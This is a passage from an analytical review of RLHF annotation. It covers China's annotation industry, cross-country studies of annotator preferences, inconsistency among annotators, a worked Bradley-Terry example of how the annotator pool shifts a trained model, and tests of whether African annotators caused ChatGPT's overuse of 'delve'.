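The law probably explains part of this pattern. People at major AI companies told the researchers that "double walls" keep foreign data out of China and Chinese data in, which makes outsourcing abroad extremely difficult. Hovde also reports that Chinese developers can be required to use data processed in mainland China. But the fieldwork ended two months before the government relaxed its export rules, so the restrictions may be looser now. Even during the fieldwork, the separation wasn't complete, since a team leader at the Guizhou base described a United Nations project in which annotators identified shelters in a refugee camp.

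Companies also limit who may annotate to protect commercial secrets. An engineer explained that the data a company labels reveals what it plans to develop next. Running its own annotation base often costs a company more than outsourcing, even after subsidies, and the researchers found that companies pay the difference mainly for confidentiality. They might well do so even without an export law.

Subsidies seem to influence which Chinese town gets the work more than whether it stays in China. Local governments offer at least three years rent-free and often cover running costs, and Chongqing gave one company four floors of a skyscraper. These offers draw companies to particular provinces, but they aren't evidence that the work would otherwise have gone to Kenya.

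Chinese companies have little financial reason to send annotation abroad, because they can find wages in Guizhou similar to those in Nairobi. Annotators at the bases earned a basic salary of 1,500 yuan a month, or about $209, plus bonuses for the amount they completed. This is close to what many annotators reported in the Kenyan survey. The figures come from different years and don't include the same things, but the gap is much smaller than the one between Kenya and the United States, which lets American companies save a great deal by sending work to Nairobi.

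Language is the hardest factor to separate from the others. Chinese companies have no equivalent of Kenya or Madagascar, a large low-income country where many people speak the client's language. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this but consider security and politics more relevant, because image labeling also stays in China, though it often requires no Chinese. This argument is reasonable for images but much weaker for preference data, because an annotator who compares two Chinese answers must read Chinese well. Language alone might keep most of those jobs in China even without the export rules.

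English-language feedback for Chinese models would be a better test, because annotators in many countries could supply it. Mercor reportedly plans to seek customers among Chinese developers, which suggests the company believes it can legally sell them judgments made outside China, at least for prompts that contain no Chinese users' data.

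## Do people in different countries judge the same answers differently?

Sometimes they do, but an annotator's country is a poor predictor of which answer that person will prefer. Studies have found gaps between countries ranging from almost nothing to 26 percentage points, depending on the question and the answers offered. People in the same country also disagree a great deal. When two countries differ, it is hard to tell whether values are the cause, because their annotators often also differ in language, pay and understanding of the task.

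### The first international datasets

The question became testable when researchers began to publish individual ratings along with details of who gave them. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations. In one part, 173 annotators in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. That is enough for a researcher to distinguish disagreement between the countries from disagreement within them. But the paper concentrates on another part, in which 123 annotators in the United States judged 350 conversations, because that group was better balanced. The paper is therefore better evidence about disagreement among Americans than about differences between Americans and Indians.

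In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, how offensive they found a set of English social media comments. Agreement was low everywhere, partly because the researchers had picked many comments that were likely to divide people. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people in the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people in different regions. The gap was widest for sub-Saharan Africa (0.14 within the region and 0.10 with outsiders), and there was no gap for the region centered on China.

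The same study lists comments on which regions reached opposite verdicts. For example, annotators in North America and the Arab countries judged a complaint about transgender athletes offensive, while those in Western Europe and the region around India did not. These examples are weaker evidence of regional differences than they seem, because a comment might have only three annotators per region. If 60% of people everywhere found a comment offensive, the majority of a three-person panel would still judge it inoffensive 35% of the time. On average, nearly three of the eight regions would appear to disagree with the rest by chance alone.

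In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) directly studied preferences about chatbot answers. In late 2023, 1,500 English-speaking annotators, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 models and scored the answers with a slider. Model rankings varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, a small Llama model from Meta fell seven places among annotators in Asia, a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States.

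Some of that movement is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 annotators, the results varied so much that it was hard to separate the ten best models. About 600 of the 1,500 annotators were in the British and American samples, leaving roughly 900 for the rest of the world. Annotators also wrote their own prompts, so a model could do badly in a region because people there asked about things it handled poorly. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

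### What Community Alignment found in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest study so far, which consists of a survey and a preference dataset called Community Alignment. The project was based mainly at Meta.

For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and picked a favorite from four short answers to each. Three of the answers expressed different values, with two leaning in opposite directions and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Professional translators put nearly all the material into the local languages, and in India half the respondents read it in Hindi and half in English.

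Most of the prompts tested two contrasts that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first is between "traditional" values (religion, family ties and respect for authority) and "secular-rational" values (reason and individual choice). The second is between "survival" values (economic and physical security) and "self-expression" values (personal autonomy and tolerance). These contrasts separate countries quite well in the original poll, but in this survey the five countries had similar distributions, and people within each country were spread widely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because this survey used everyday prompts, while the original poll asks about topics such as God, abortion and national pride.

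Americans chose Llama's default answer 61% of the time, compared with 53% for Italians, 51% for the French, 45% for Brazilians and 35% for Indians. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of their main analysis because the default usually leaned toward self-expression or secular values, which gave people two options at that end. Excluding them was sensible, but it also removed the choices on which the countries differed most.

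Indians may have liked the default less because of its values, its style or its wording in translation. Careless answers could account for a little of the gap. Someone who clicks at random among four answers picks the default 25% of the time, so if a fifth of Indian respondents did that and the rest chose like Americans, the Indian figure would be about 54%. For the figure to fall to 35%, more than 70% of them would have had to click at random. That seems very unlikely, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in preference.

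The spread within each country is harder to interpret. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two contrasts, or seven on each if the prompts were evenly split. Excluding default choices leaves the average American with fewer than three choices on each contrast and the average Indian with between four and five. Scores based on so few choices would vary widely even if everyone in a country had the same values. The survey is good evidence that the five national averages were close on these prompts, but it probably exaggerates how much individuals differ.

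### When all the answers are alike

Annotators' choices can reveal a difference in values only if the answers differ in those values. Suppose a prompt asks for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for one's career, and all four answers recommend new challenges and personal growth. An annotator who thinks a steady income for the family matters more cannot show this by choosing among them. She will choose the best-written answer, as will an annotator who believes in personal growth, so the data will show agreement even though their values differ.

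Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens by giving the survey prompts to 21 models and having another model classify the values in their answers. In English, nearly every model leaned toward secular over traditional values and self-expression over survival values. The researchers estimated that only 41% of the people surveyed shared those leanings. The exact figure is doubtful because each person's score came from a handful of choices, while each model's came from dozens of prompts. A simpler count avoids this problem. When a model produced four answers to a prompt, the usual maximum in this kind of work, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer leaning toward traditional values or, on the other contrast, toward survival values.

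The researchers then tested whether a model could learn an unusual preference from such data. They used another AI model to simulate an annotator who always picks the more traditional answer, and trained a small Llama model on its choices. When the simulated annotator chose among four ordinary Llama answers, the trained model gave the more traditional answer in only 49% of comparisons with the original model, so it had not learned the preference. The figure was 56% with PRISM's answers, which came from 21 different models, and 81% when the researchers had asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" at once.

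When the answers were all alike, even a perfectly consistent group of traditional annotators could barely change the model, so hiring a mixed group from five countries would presumably have even less effect. For the same reason, agreement between countries in older preference data isn't good evidence of shared values.

The Community Alignment dataset uses the more varied answers. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same choice. Each prompt in Anthropic's early data and in PRISM had only one annotator. Zhang and colleagues present the dataset mainly as a resource for others and draw their conclusions about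 national differences from the survey.

### A study that found almost no national difference

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Google, avoids the problem of similar answers by offering people two opposite courses of action. The researchers turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager whose team fears layoffs asks whether to admit to being just as frightened. Ten annotators from a pool of 550 judged each dilemma, and the researchers calculated how often each group favored the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled option.

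Annotators from different countries made nearly identical choices. Those from the United States, England and everywhere else all chose the empathetic option 42% of the time. The largest national gap was four points, on emotional control (46% for Americans and 50% for the English). Men and women differed by no more than two points. Age made slightly more difference. Annotators under 35 chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

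The result is fairly convincing for Americans and the English, who supplied about 93% of the ratings, but it is weak evidence about anyone else. All other nationalities share one category, which has only 357 ratings for assertiveness. That gives a margin of error of about five points even if every rating came from a different person. Taubenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the pool was mostly American and British and recommend repeating the study more widely.

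Averages can also hide differences. If Americans were keener than the English to confront a colleague but less keen to challenge a boss, both groups could still have the same average score for assertiveness. Comparing the two groups' judgments on each dilemma would be a stricter test, but with ten annotators per dilemma the results would be very noisy.

The study does support the idea that models offer people too narrow a choice. On dilemmas that split the annotators evenly, repeated answers from a single model agreed more than 90% of the time on average. Answers from ten models of different families still agreed at least 83% of the time, so using models from several companies would restore little of the missing variety.

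### Country, individual, topic and task

No study seems to have measured the influence of country, individual, topic and task in one analysis, so nobody can say what percentage of the differences in judgment each explains. But some rough comparisons are possible.

Even a large gap between countries explains little of the variation in individual choices. Suppose again that 60% of Americans and 50% of Indians prefer the blunter of two answers, and that a study includes equal numbers of each. Country then accounts for 1% of the variance in people's choices. The 26-point gap between Americans and Indians over Llama's default answer would account for about 7%. The rest comes from differences between people in the same country, differences between prompts, and chance.

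Country can explain a small share of the variance and still matter for training, because a reward model learns what annotators prefer on average. If 55% of annotators in one country prefer an answer and 45% do in another, country explains only 1% of the variance, but the winning answer changes. If the shares are 80% and 70%, the gap is just as large, but the same answer wins in both countries. Moving work between countries should therefore have the most effect on prompts where annotators are closely divided.

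Who the individual annotators are usually seems to matter more than where they live. Joni Salminen and colleagues reached that conclusion about online hate in 2018. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared stories written by different models, and in 12 of 18 comparisons the votes varied more between annotators than between pairs of stories. GPT-5 looked almost certain to be the overall favorite over the older GPT-4o, but the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the chance involved in which annotators they had recruited. That study isn't about countries, but the same caution applies to studies that are. A study that collects 10,000 ratings from 20 people in each of two countries still has only 20 people from each.

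Moral outlook can be a better guide than region to whether annotators agree, but not reliably. Davani and colleagues sorted their annotators into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about values such as loyalty, fairness and purity. Members of one group agreed with one another more than people in any region did (0.18, against a maximum of 0.14). Another group scored only 0.07, and its members agreed more with outsiders than with one another.

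Judgments also depend on the topic. In Davani and colleagues' data, annotators from different regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religious group, gay people or transgender people, and least about comments chosen for their moral language. In PRISM, the open model Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. So two countries could appear to prefer different models only because annotators in one had more conversations about controversial subjects.

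The effect of the task is harder to judge, because studies that set different tasks also recruited different people. The survey by Zhang and colleagues found no national differences in values on everyday requests, and Davani and colleagues found modest regional differences on offensive language. These results are consistent with national differences appearing mainly on moral and political questions. That can be at most part of the explanation, because the gap over Llama's default answer arose on everyday requests.

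### Are the ratings real preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an annotator's rating often doesn't express a real preference, although everything so far assumes that it does. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion and make up preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

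To test this, researchers looked for annotators in PRISM who had scored nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. In 44 of these, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 to the lack of any real preference. For example, one annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which the user and the model say hello to each other. The researchers attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because they found it balanced one time and evasive the other.

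In some of these cases, an annotator's scores may have varied because of the other answers shown, even if their preferences were stable. PRISM annotators saw up to four answers to an opening prompt, so a plain greeting might have scored 100 beside three poor answers and 10 beside three charming ones.

That objection doesn't apply in the same way to the researchers' second dataset, PluriHarms, because its annotators rated how harmful a prompt was. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. Annotators' paired ratings of these prompts differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

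#### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. Their ratings also differed systematically, as the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

This could create a false national difference. If 30% of annotators in one country and 60% in another were inconsistent, and the 13-point gap held in both, the second country's average harm score would be about four points lower. Its people would look more tolerant of dangerous requests even if the two populations had the same values.

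But the 18.6% figure does not show that the remaining verdicts are better. An annotator who rates almost every prompt close to 100 will look consistent because their scores have little room to vary. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore partly select for severe ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Their result does show that the majority verdict depends heavily on which annotators a project keeps.

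They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. That makes it less likely that one country's annotators are much more erratic than another's, but the dataset's 100 annotators are too few to rule it out. If the inconsistency is similar everywhere, it mainly makes real differences between countries harder to detect.

Careful, consistent annotators can still produce misleading data if they understand the criteria differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and another practical. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal this, because each could give the same score every time. If annotators in one country tended to expect comfort and those in another wanted facts, the data would suggest that the two countries liked different answers, even though the difference came from how annotators interpreted "helpful".

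### Telling culture apart from language, pay and fatigue

The studies above control for some of these other causes, but none seems to control for all of them at once.

Language is the most obvious obstacle to comparing judgments across countries. Zhang and colleagues let most annotators judge answers in their native language, but wrote the instructions in English and required explanations in English so that managers could check the work. The Brazilian and Italian annotators therefore all knew some English, unlike many people in their countries. The answers themselves can also change with the language. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi. If a study has a model write new answers in each language, people in different countries aren't judging the same answers.

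Researchers can separate the effects of language and country by randomly assigning bilingual people in one country to read in one language or the other. The survey came close to this in India, where half of the respondents read in Hindi and half in English. But respondents chose their language, and those who prefer English may be richer or more educated. Comparing countries that share a language, such as France and Madagascar, would also help, because the country varies while the language stays the same.

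In Davani and colleagues' study, annotators could reply that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region centered on China. Poor English would not explain this odd result. Annotators in the latter two regions may have guessed because they feared losing work if they admitted confusion. The researchers dropped the "don't understand" replies, but they couldn't identify guesses, which would have stayed in the data and looked like regional opinion.

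Pay affects who takes the job and how carefully they work. Kirk and colleagues paid everyone £9 an hour, which is a much better wage in some countries than in others. Davani and colleagues paid more than the usual local rate, and the supplier of Community Alignment's annotators paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. None of these approaches makes the incentives equal across countries. A researcher could vary pay at random within each country to see whether the ratings change.

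Tiredness may have similar effects. PRISM took people 70 minutes on average, even though it told the models to keep answers under 50 words, partly to reduce fatigue. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data to study personalized models, mentions the same precaution. Shuffling the items keeps fatigue from affecting some more than others. Repeating a few early items near the end would show whether people in one country had grown more careless than people in another.

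Researchers can test whether annotators understand a criterion differently by defining it for only some of them. Davani and colleagues gave half of their annotators a definition of extremely offensive language and left the others to use their own. If regional gaps are smaller among annotators given the definition, part of the disagreement was about what the term meant. Researchers can also match annotators from two countries who agree on the clear cases, find the items on which they still disagree, and interview them to establish what they thought the question meant.

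Annotators in two countries may differ in age, sex and education. Among Community Alignment's Indian annotators, 69% were men, 74% were between 18 and 34, and more than 80% had completed at least a first degree or similar course. The American group was 55% male, and 42% were in that age range. A simple comparison of the two would partly compare young men with a more mixed group. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people, roughly balanced within each country by age, sex and ethnicity. They could not balance it by education, partly because the work required English, and annotators over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software.

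## Does changing the annotators change the model?

Changing the annotators can change the model. The size of the change depends on how much the groups of annotators disagree, what share of the comparisons each group supplies and how heavily the developer trains the model on those comparisons. In experiments with small models, researchers have measurably shifted a model's answers by changing which social group supplied the ratings. The evidence that annotators' countries have a similar effect is weaker. The best-known claim, that African annotators caused ChatGPT's overuse of the word "delve", remains unproven.

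### A worked example

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, called its reward, and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer X to answer Y depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

chance that X beats Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*)), where *g* is X's reward minus Y's reward

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if annotators prefer X with probability *p*, the gap must be ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

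Suppose that for the career prompt, answer X suggests resigning and answer Y suggests patience. Annotators in group A prefer X 80% of the time, and those in group B prefer it 30% of the time. If group A supplies 90% of the comparisons, the whole pool prefers X 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of the time. Those are odds of 3 to 1, so the reward gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The developer then trains the main model to maximize expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. With a penalty of strength *τ*, the ideal solution multiplies the starting odds of X over Y by e^(*g*/*τ*). *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent relation, which is the basis of one method that skips the reward model. If *τ* is 0.5 and the starting odds are even, a gap *g* of 1.10 makes the model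 favor X by 9 to 1.

| Group A's share of comparisons | Pool prefers X | Reward gap | Odds of X over Y in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 | 16 to 1 |
| 90% | 75% | 1.10 | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | 0.44 to 1 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | 0.18 to 1 |

If a developer cuts group A's share from 90% to 50%, the model still favors X, but much less strongly. If the share falls below 40%, the model favors Y.

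In this example the trained model is more one-sided than its annotators. When the pool prefers X 75% of the time, the model gives X 90% of the time. A penalty strength of 1 would make the model match the pool exactly. With a strength of 0.1, the model would favor the majority's choice by more than 7 to 1, even when an evenly mixed pool prefers it only 55% of the time. A modest change in who the annotators are can therefore cause a larger change in the model.

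The starting model matters too. If it began with odds of 20 to 1 against X, a ninefold increase in the odds of X would still leave Y more than twice as likely as X.

### What the example assumes

The calculation requires enough comparisons to measure the pool's preference accurately. If the pool prefers X 55% of the time, a sample of 100 comparisons will show a majority for Y about 13% of the time, and developers often have only one comparison per prompt. The reward model therefore has to learn from similar prompts as well, so its estimate for any one prompt is approximate. Training also stops short of the ideal solution, and a real model can give many answers besides X and Y.

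The table shows shares of comparisons, not of annotators. About 20 annotators produced most of Anthropic's early data, so a headcount by country could have been a poor measure of each country's influence.

For their preferences to cancel out, both groups must also judge the same kinds of prompts, because a reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer. If group A judged only English prompts and group B only Hindi ones, a reward model could in principle learn a different preference for each language. Hiring annotators in India to judge Hindi prompts could therefore have a very different effect from moving existing English work there.

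### What a single reward hides

The two groups disagree sharply, with reward gaps of 1.39 and −0.85, but the evenly mixed pool has a gap of 0.20, which looks like a mild preference for X. A pool in which every annotator was nearly indifferent could produce exactly the same reward.

The reward also reflects which answers people choose, but not how much they care about the choice. If group A slightly prefers the advice to resign, while group B considers it irresponsible toward a family that depends on the salary, each person's choice still counts the same. The developer also cannot detect dissatisfaction from the size of the rewards, because comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards, and adding ten to every reward would leave those differences unchanged.

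*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes diverse annotator pools from representative ones, which people often confuse when they call for better pools. A diverse pool contains a wide range of relevant differences, while a representative pool roughly matches the makeup of the population. The paper cautions that reward models may fail to account for differing preferences even if the pool is well chosen.

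The worked example shows how a model can favor the smaller group's preferred answer even when its annotators are representative of its users. Suppose 45% of users belong to group A and 55% to group B, and the developer recruits annotators in exactly those proportions. The pool prefers X 52.5% of the time, so the model favors X, although group B usually prefers Y. This happens because group A's members agree with one another more than group B's members do.

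### Training on different social groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the annotators but kept the material and training method the same. They recruited 1,095 people, including 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts were all about gender, and Americans read them in English while Germans read them in German.

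The researchers then used that method, called direct preference optimization, to train separate versions of seven small models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained one version on women's ratings and another on men's, and did the same for liberals and conservatives and for White and Black annotators. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings.

All three changes affected the model. Versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between versions trained on White and Black annotators' ratings was 0.046. Each answer was scored as either emotionally aware or not, so each gap amounts to about five answers in every hundred. Versions trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. These gaps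 are all unlikely to be due to chance.

In each case, the model that scored better on a quality was trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly on it. For example, women had rated the answers as more toxic than men had, and the models trained on women's ratings were less toxic. The changes were also specific to the quality being rated, as training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness, and training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not change toxicity.

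#### How large the changes were

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models. The difference between women's and men's ratings was about a seventh of that.

Several technical decisions mattered more than the annotators' gender. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.044 more than reducing the same ratings to agree or disagree. Keeping every rating lowered it by 0.084 more than taking a majority vote. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, the choice between two training methods made a difference of 0.139. A developer could therefore recruit a balanced team of annotators and then lose much of the team's influence when processing their ratings.

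The disagreement between annotators seems to have contained useful information. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though averaging, like a majority vote, leaves only one rating per answer. Some of the advantage of keeping every rating over taking a majority vote may still come from having more data, since each answer had about three ratings.

#### How far the result extends to countries

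Ali and colleagues did not train separate models on German and American feedback. Living in Germany had no statistically significant effect on any of the five ratings once they accounted for age, gender, politics and ethnicity. The effect on helpfulness, which Germans rated slightly lower, came closest to significance. If annotators in the two countries gave similar ratings, swapping one group for the other would probably have changed the models little. Both countries are rich and Western, though, so we can't infer much from this about replacing Americans with Kenyans or Filipinos.

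The comparison by ethnicity is harder to interpret than the others. Only 138 annotators were Black, so it used at most 690 ratings from each group. Most of the Black annotators probably lived in the United States, while the White annotators came from both countries, so differences in language or country could have contributed to the gap.

The answers were also unusual because they came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes instructed to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. This gave annotators clear differences to react to. Changing the annotators might matter less with the more uniform answers in most preference data.

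Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out over many answers, but a consistent bias could skew the results. If GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness much as American liberals do, models trained on liberals' ratings would score higher even if conservatives found their answers no more sensitive.

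### Training on native speakers' judgments

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of country. The researchers collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, including social norms, proverbs and everyday habits. Native speakers rated answers from nine models from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question.

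The models generally improved, but by very different amounts. On Chinese questions, one model's average score rose from 3.78 to 4.88, while Mistral 7B's rose only from 3.53 to 3.61. Gemma 2 9B gained 0.40 points in Chinese, 0.51 in Arabic and 0.19 in Japanese. The native ratings also worked better than general-purpose preference data, even though the general data had 3 to 17 times as many examples.

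This shows that a small amount of carefully chosen feedback can change a model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the annotators' country. The general data had different questions as well as different judges, so the improvement could have come simply from asking about Chinese weddings. Adding questions about foreign cultures also helped, raising the average on Arab questions from 2.98 to 3.50. A stricter test would have people in China and the United States judge the same answers to the same Chinese questions, then train one model on each set of judgments.

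Another limitation is the small number of annotators. Two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers did most of the work, and nine others checked a sample, so one person's opinions could easily have influenced the results for a whole culture.

The annotators in *CARE* agreed closely with the people who checked their work, with scores of 0.84 to 0.92 out of 1. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement about toxicity within social groups was only 0.33 to 0.44. Many of *CARE*'s cultural questions probably had answers that most local people would recognize as right, so native annotators may have improved the models mainly by supplying knowledge, such as what guests do at a Japanese dinner, rather than by passing on different values.

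*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compares models trained on human preference data with models trained on GPT's judgments, and examines how accurately they simulate the values of different countries. This tests the effect of replacing human annotators with AI, not with annotators from another country.

### Earlier evidence on dialects and opinions

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) raised the possibility that the training that follows pretraining might serve some countries better than others. They examined nine versions of 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, at different stages of training.

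The dialect test used transcripts of a word-guessing game played in English by Americans, Indians and Nigerians. Each model read one player's hints and tried to guess the secret word. Before further training, the models did almost equally badly with all three groups, guessing about 5% to 8% of the words. Further training improved accuracy for every group, but most for Americans. One Mistral model's accuracy rose by 29 percentage points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.

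Most of this gap appeared when the models learned to imitate example answers, and later preference training made much less difference. The people or models that wrote the examples may therefore have affected dialect more than whoever compared the answers.

Ryan and colleagues also asked the models 245 questions from international opinion surveys. After training, the answers moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before training, and 3.5 points closer to American opinion afterward.

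The study can't establish that American annotators are to blame. Ryan and colleagues worked with published models and did not change the annotators themselves. Three of the four finished models had learned their preferences from GPT-4's judgments, not from people. Only Llama 2 Chat used human preference data, and Meta had not released the intermediate version needed to separate the effect of those preferences from that of the example answers.

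#### When a reward model's preferences don't reach the main model

The same study found that the reward model and the model trained with it differed. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They filled in each of 181 countries as the answer and recorded the scores from the reward model for a chatbot called Starling. The reward model's ranking of countries correlated closely with Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll (0.93).

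The Starling chatbot hardly reflected this ranking. Its own ranking resembled those of other models built on Mistral, including the untrained one. This is probably because questions about countries seldom came up while the reward model was training the chatbot, so the reward had little chance to change its answers. Even if annotators' national preferences get into a reward model, they may not visibly affect the chatbot's answers on subjects that the training prompts don't cover.

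#### Later work on values and dialects

Bhatia and colleagues studied when a model's values change during training. They used 550 questions on 11 controversial topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, saving copies along the way.

As in the dialect study, the fine-tuning data had a large and early effect. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points.

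Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference data rarely changes the values a model has already acquired, because the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar values. When they made artificial pairs of answers with clearly different values, preference training did change the model. More varied answers had a similar effect for Community Alignment's simulated annotator.

"Rarely" may be too strong. With the same ordinary preference data, one training method raised a model's support for action on climate change by 27 points and another raised it by only 1, so the result depends heavily on the method. None of these comparisons varied the annotators, and the ordinary preference data came from GPT-4's judgments.

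*Rejected Dialects* (2025) extends the work on dialects to reward models and African American Language. It points out that outsiders know little about who annotated most of the datasets used to train reward models. Without that information, researchers can show that a reward model disfavors a dialect but can't easily tell whether the annotators were responsible.

### Did African annotators cause "delve"?

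In 2024, readers noticed that scientific papers had begun to use certain words much more often. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts and found that "delves" had risen from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. When they asked ChatGPT-3.5 to write abstracts, it used "delves" 183 times per million words. They identified 21 such words, including "intricate", "underscore" and "realm".

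In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested an explanation in *The Guardian* for the model's use of words like "delve". AI companies employ annotators in Africa, and such words might be more common in Nigerian English and similar varieties. Annotators might then have preferred answers that sounded like good formal English to them, and the model would have learned to write that way. If Hern is right, the annotators' location affected a model used around the world.

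The explanation holds only if the words are more common in the annotators' English, the annotators have a stronger preference than other people for answers that contain them, and enough of the developer's feedback came from those annotators.

#### Tests of the explanation

Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different countries, and found no evidence that the words were more common in any variety of English. But this test is weak for rare words, because most of the collections contain only about a million words and "delve" normally appears about once or twice per million. If Nigerians used it three times per million, a collection of that size would still contain it once or not at all about 20% of the time.

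They also compared versions of Meta's Llama 2 from before and after the later stages of training. ChatGPT's abstracts were much more predictable than human ones to the finished version, but not to the earlier one. This suggests that something in the later training encourages the style, possibly the fine-tuning data, the preference data or both.

Next, 201 people in India compared pairs of abstracts. Overall, they had no significant preference for abstracts containing the overused words, but when an abstract opened with "delve", about 58% chose the alternative. By then "delve" was well known as a sign of AI writing, so this result may reflect the word's reputation rather than how annotators would have judged it in 2022.

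*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 400 recruits, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Juzek and Ward first identified words that a later Llama model used more after training. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million. The annotators then compared pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many of these words and one with few. They chose the abstract with more of them 52.4% of the time.

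Juzek and Ward consider this evidence that human feedback contributes to the overuse. But the preference is small and less certain than it seems. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person could supply up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. They report that result as significant, but they compare 52.4% with zero instead of the 50% expected from random guessing. The difference from 50% is only about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in eight.

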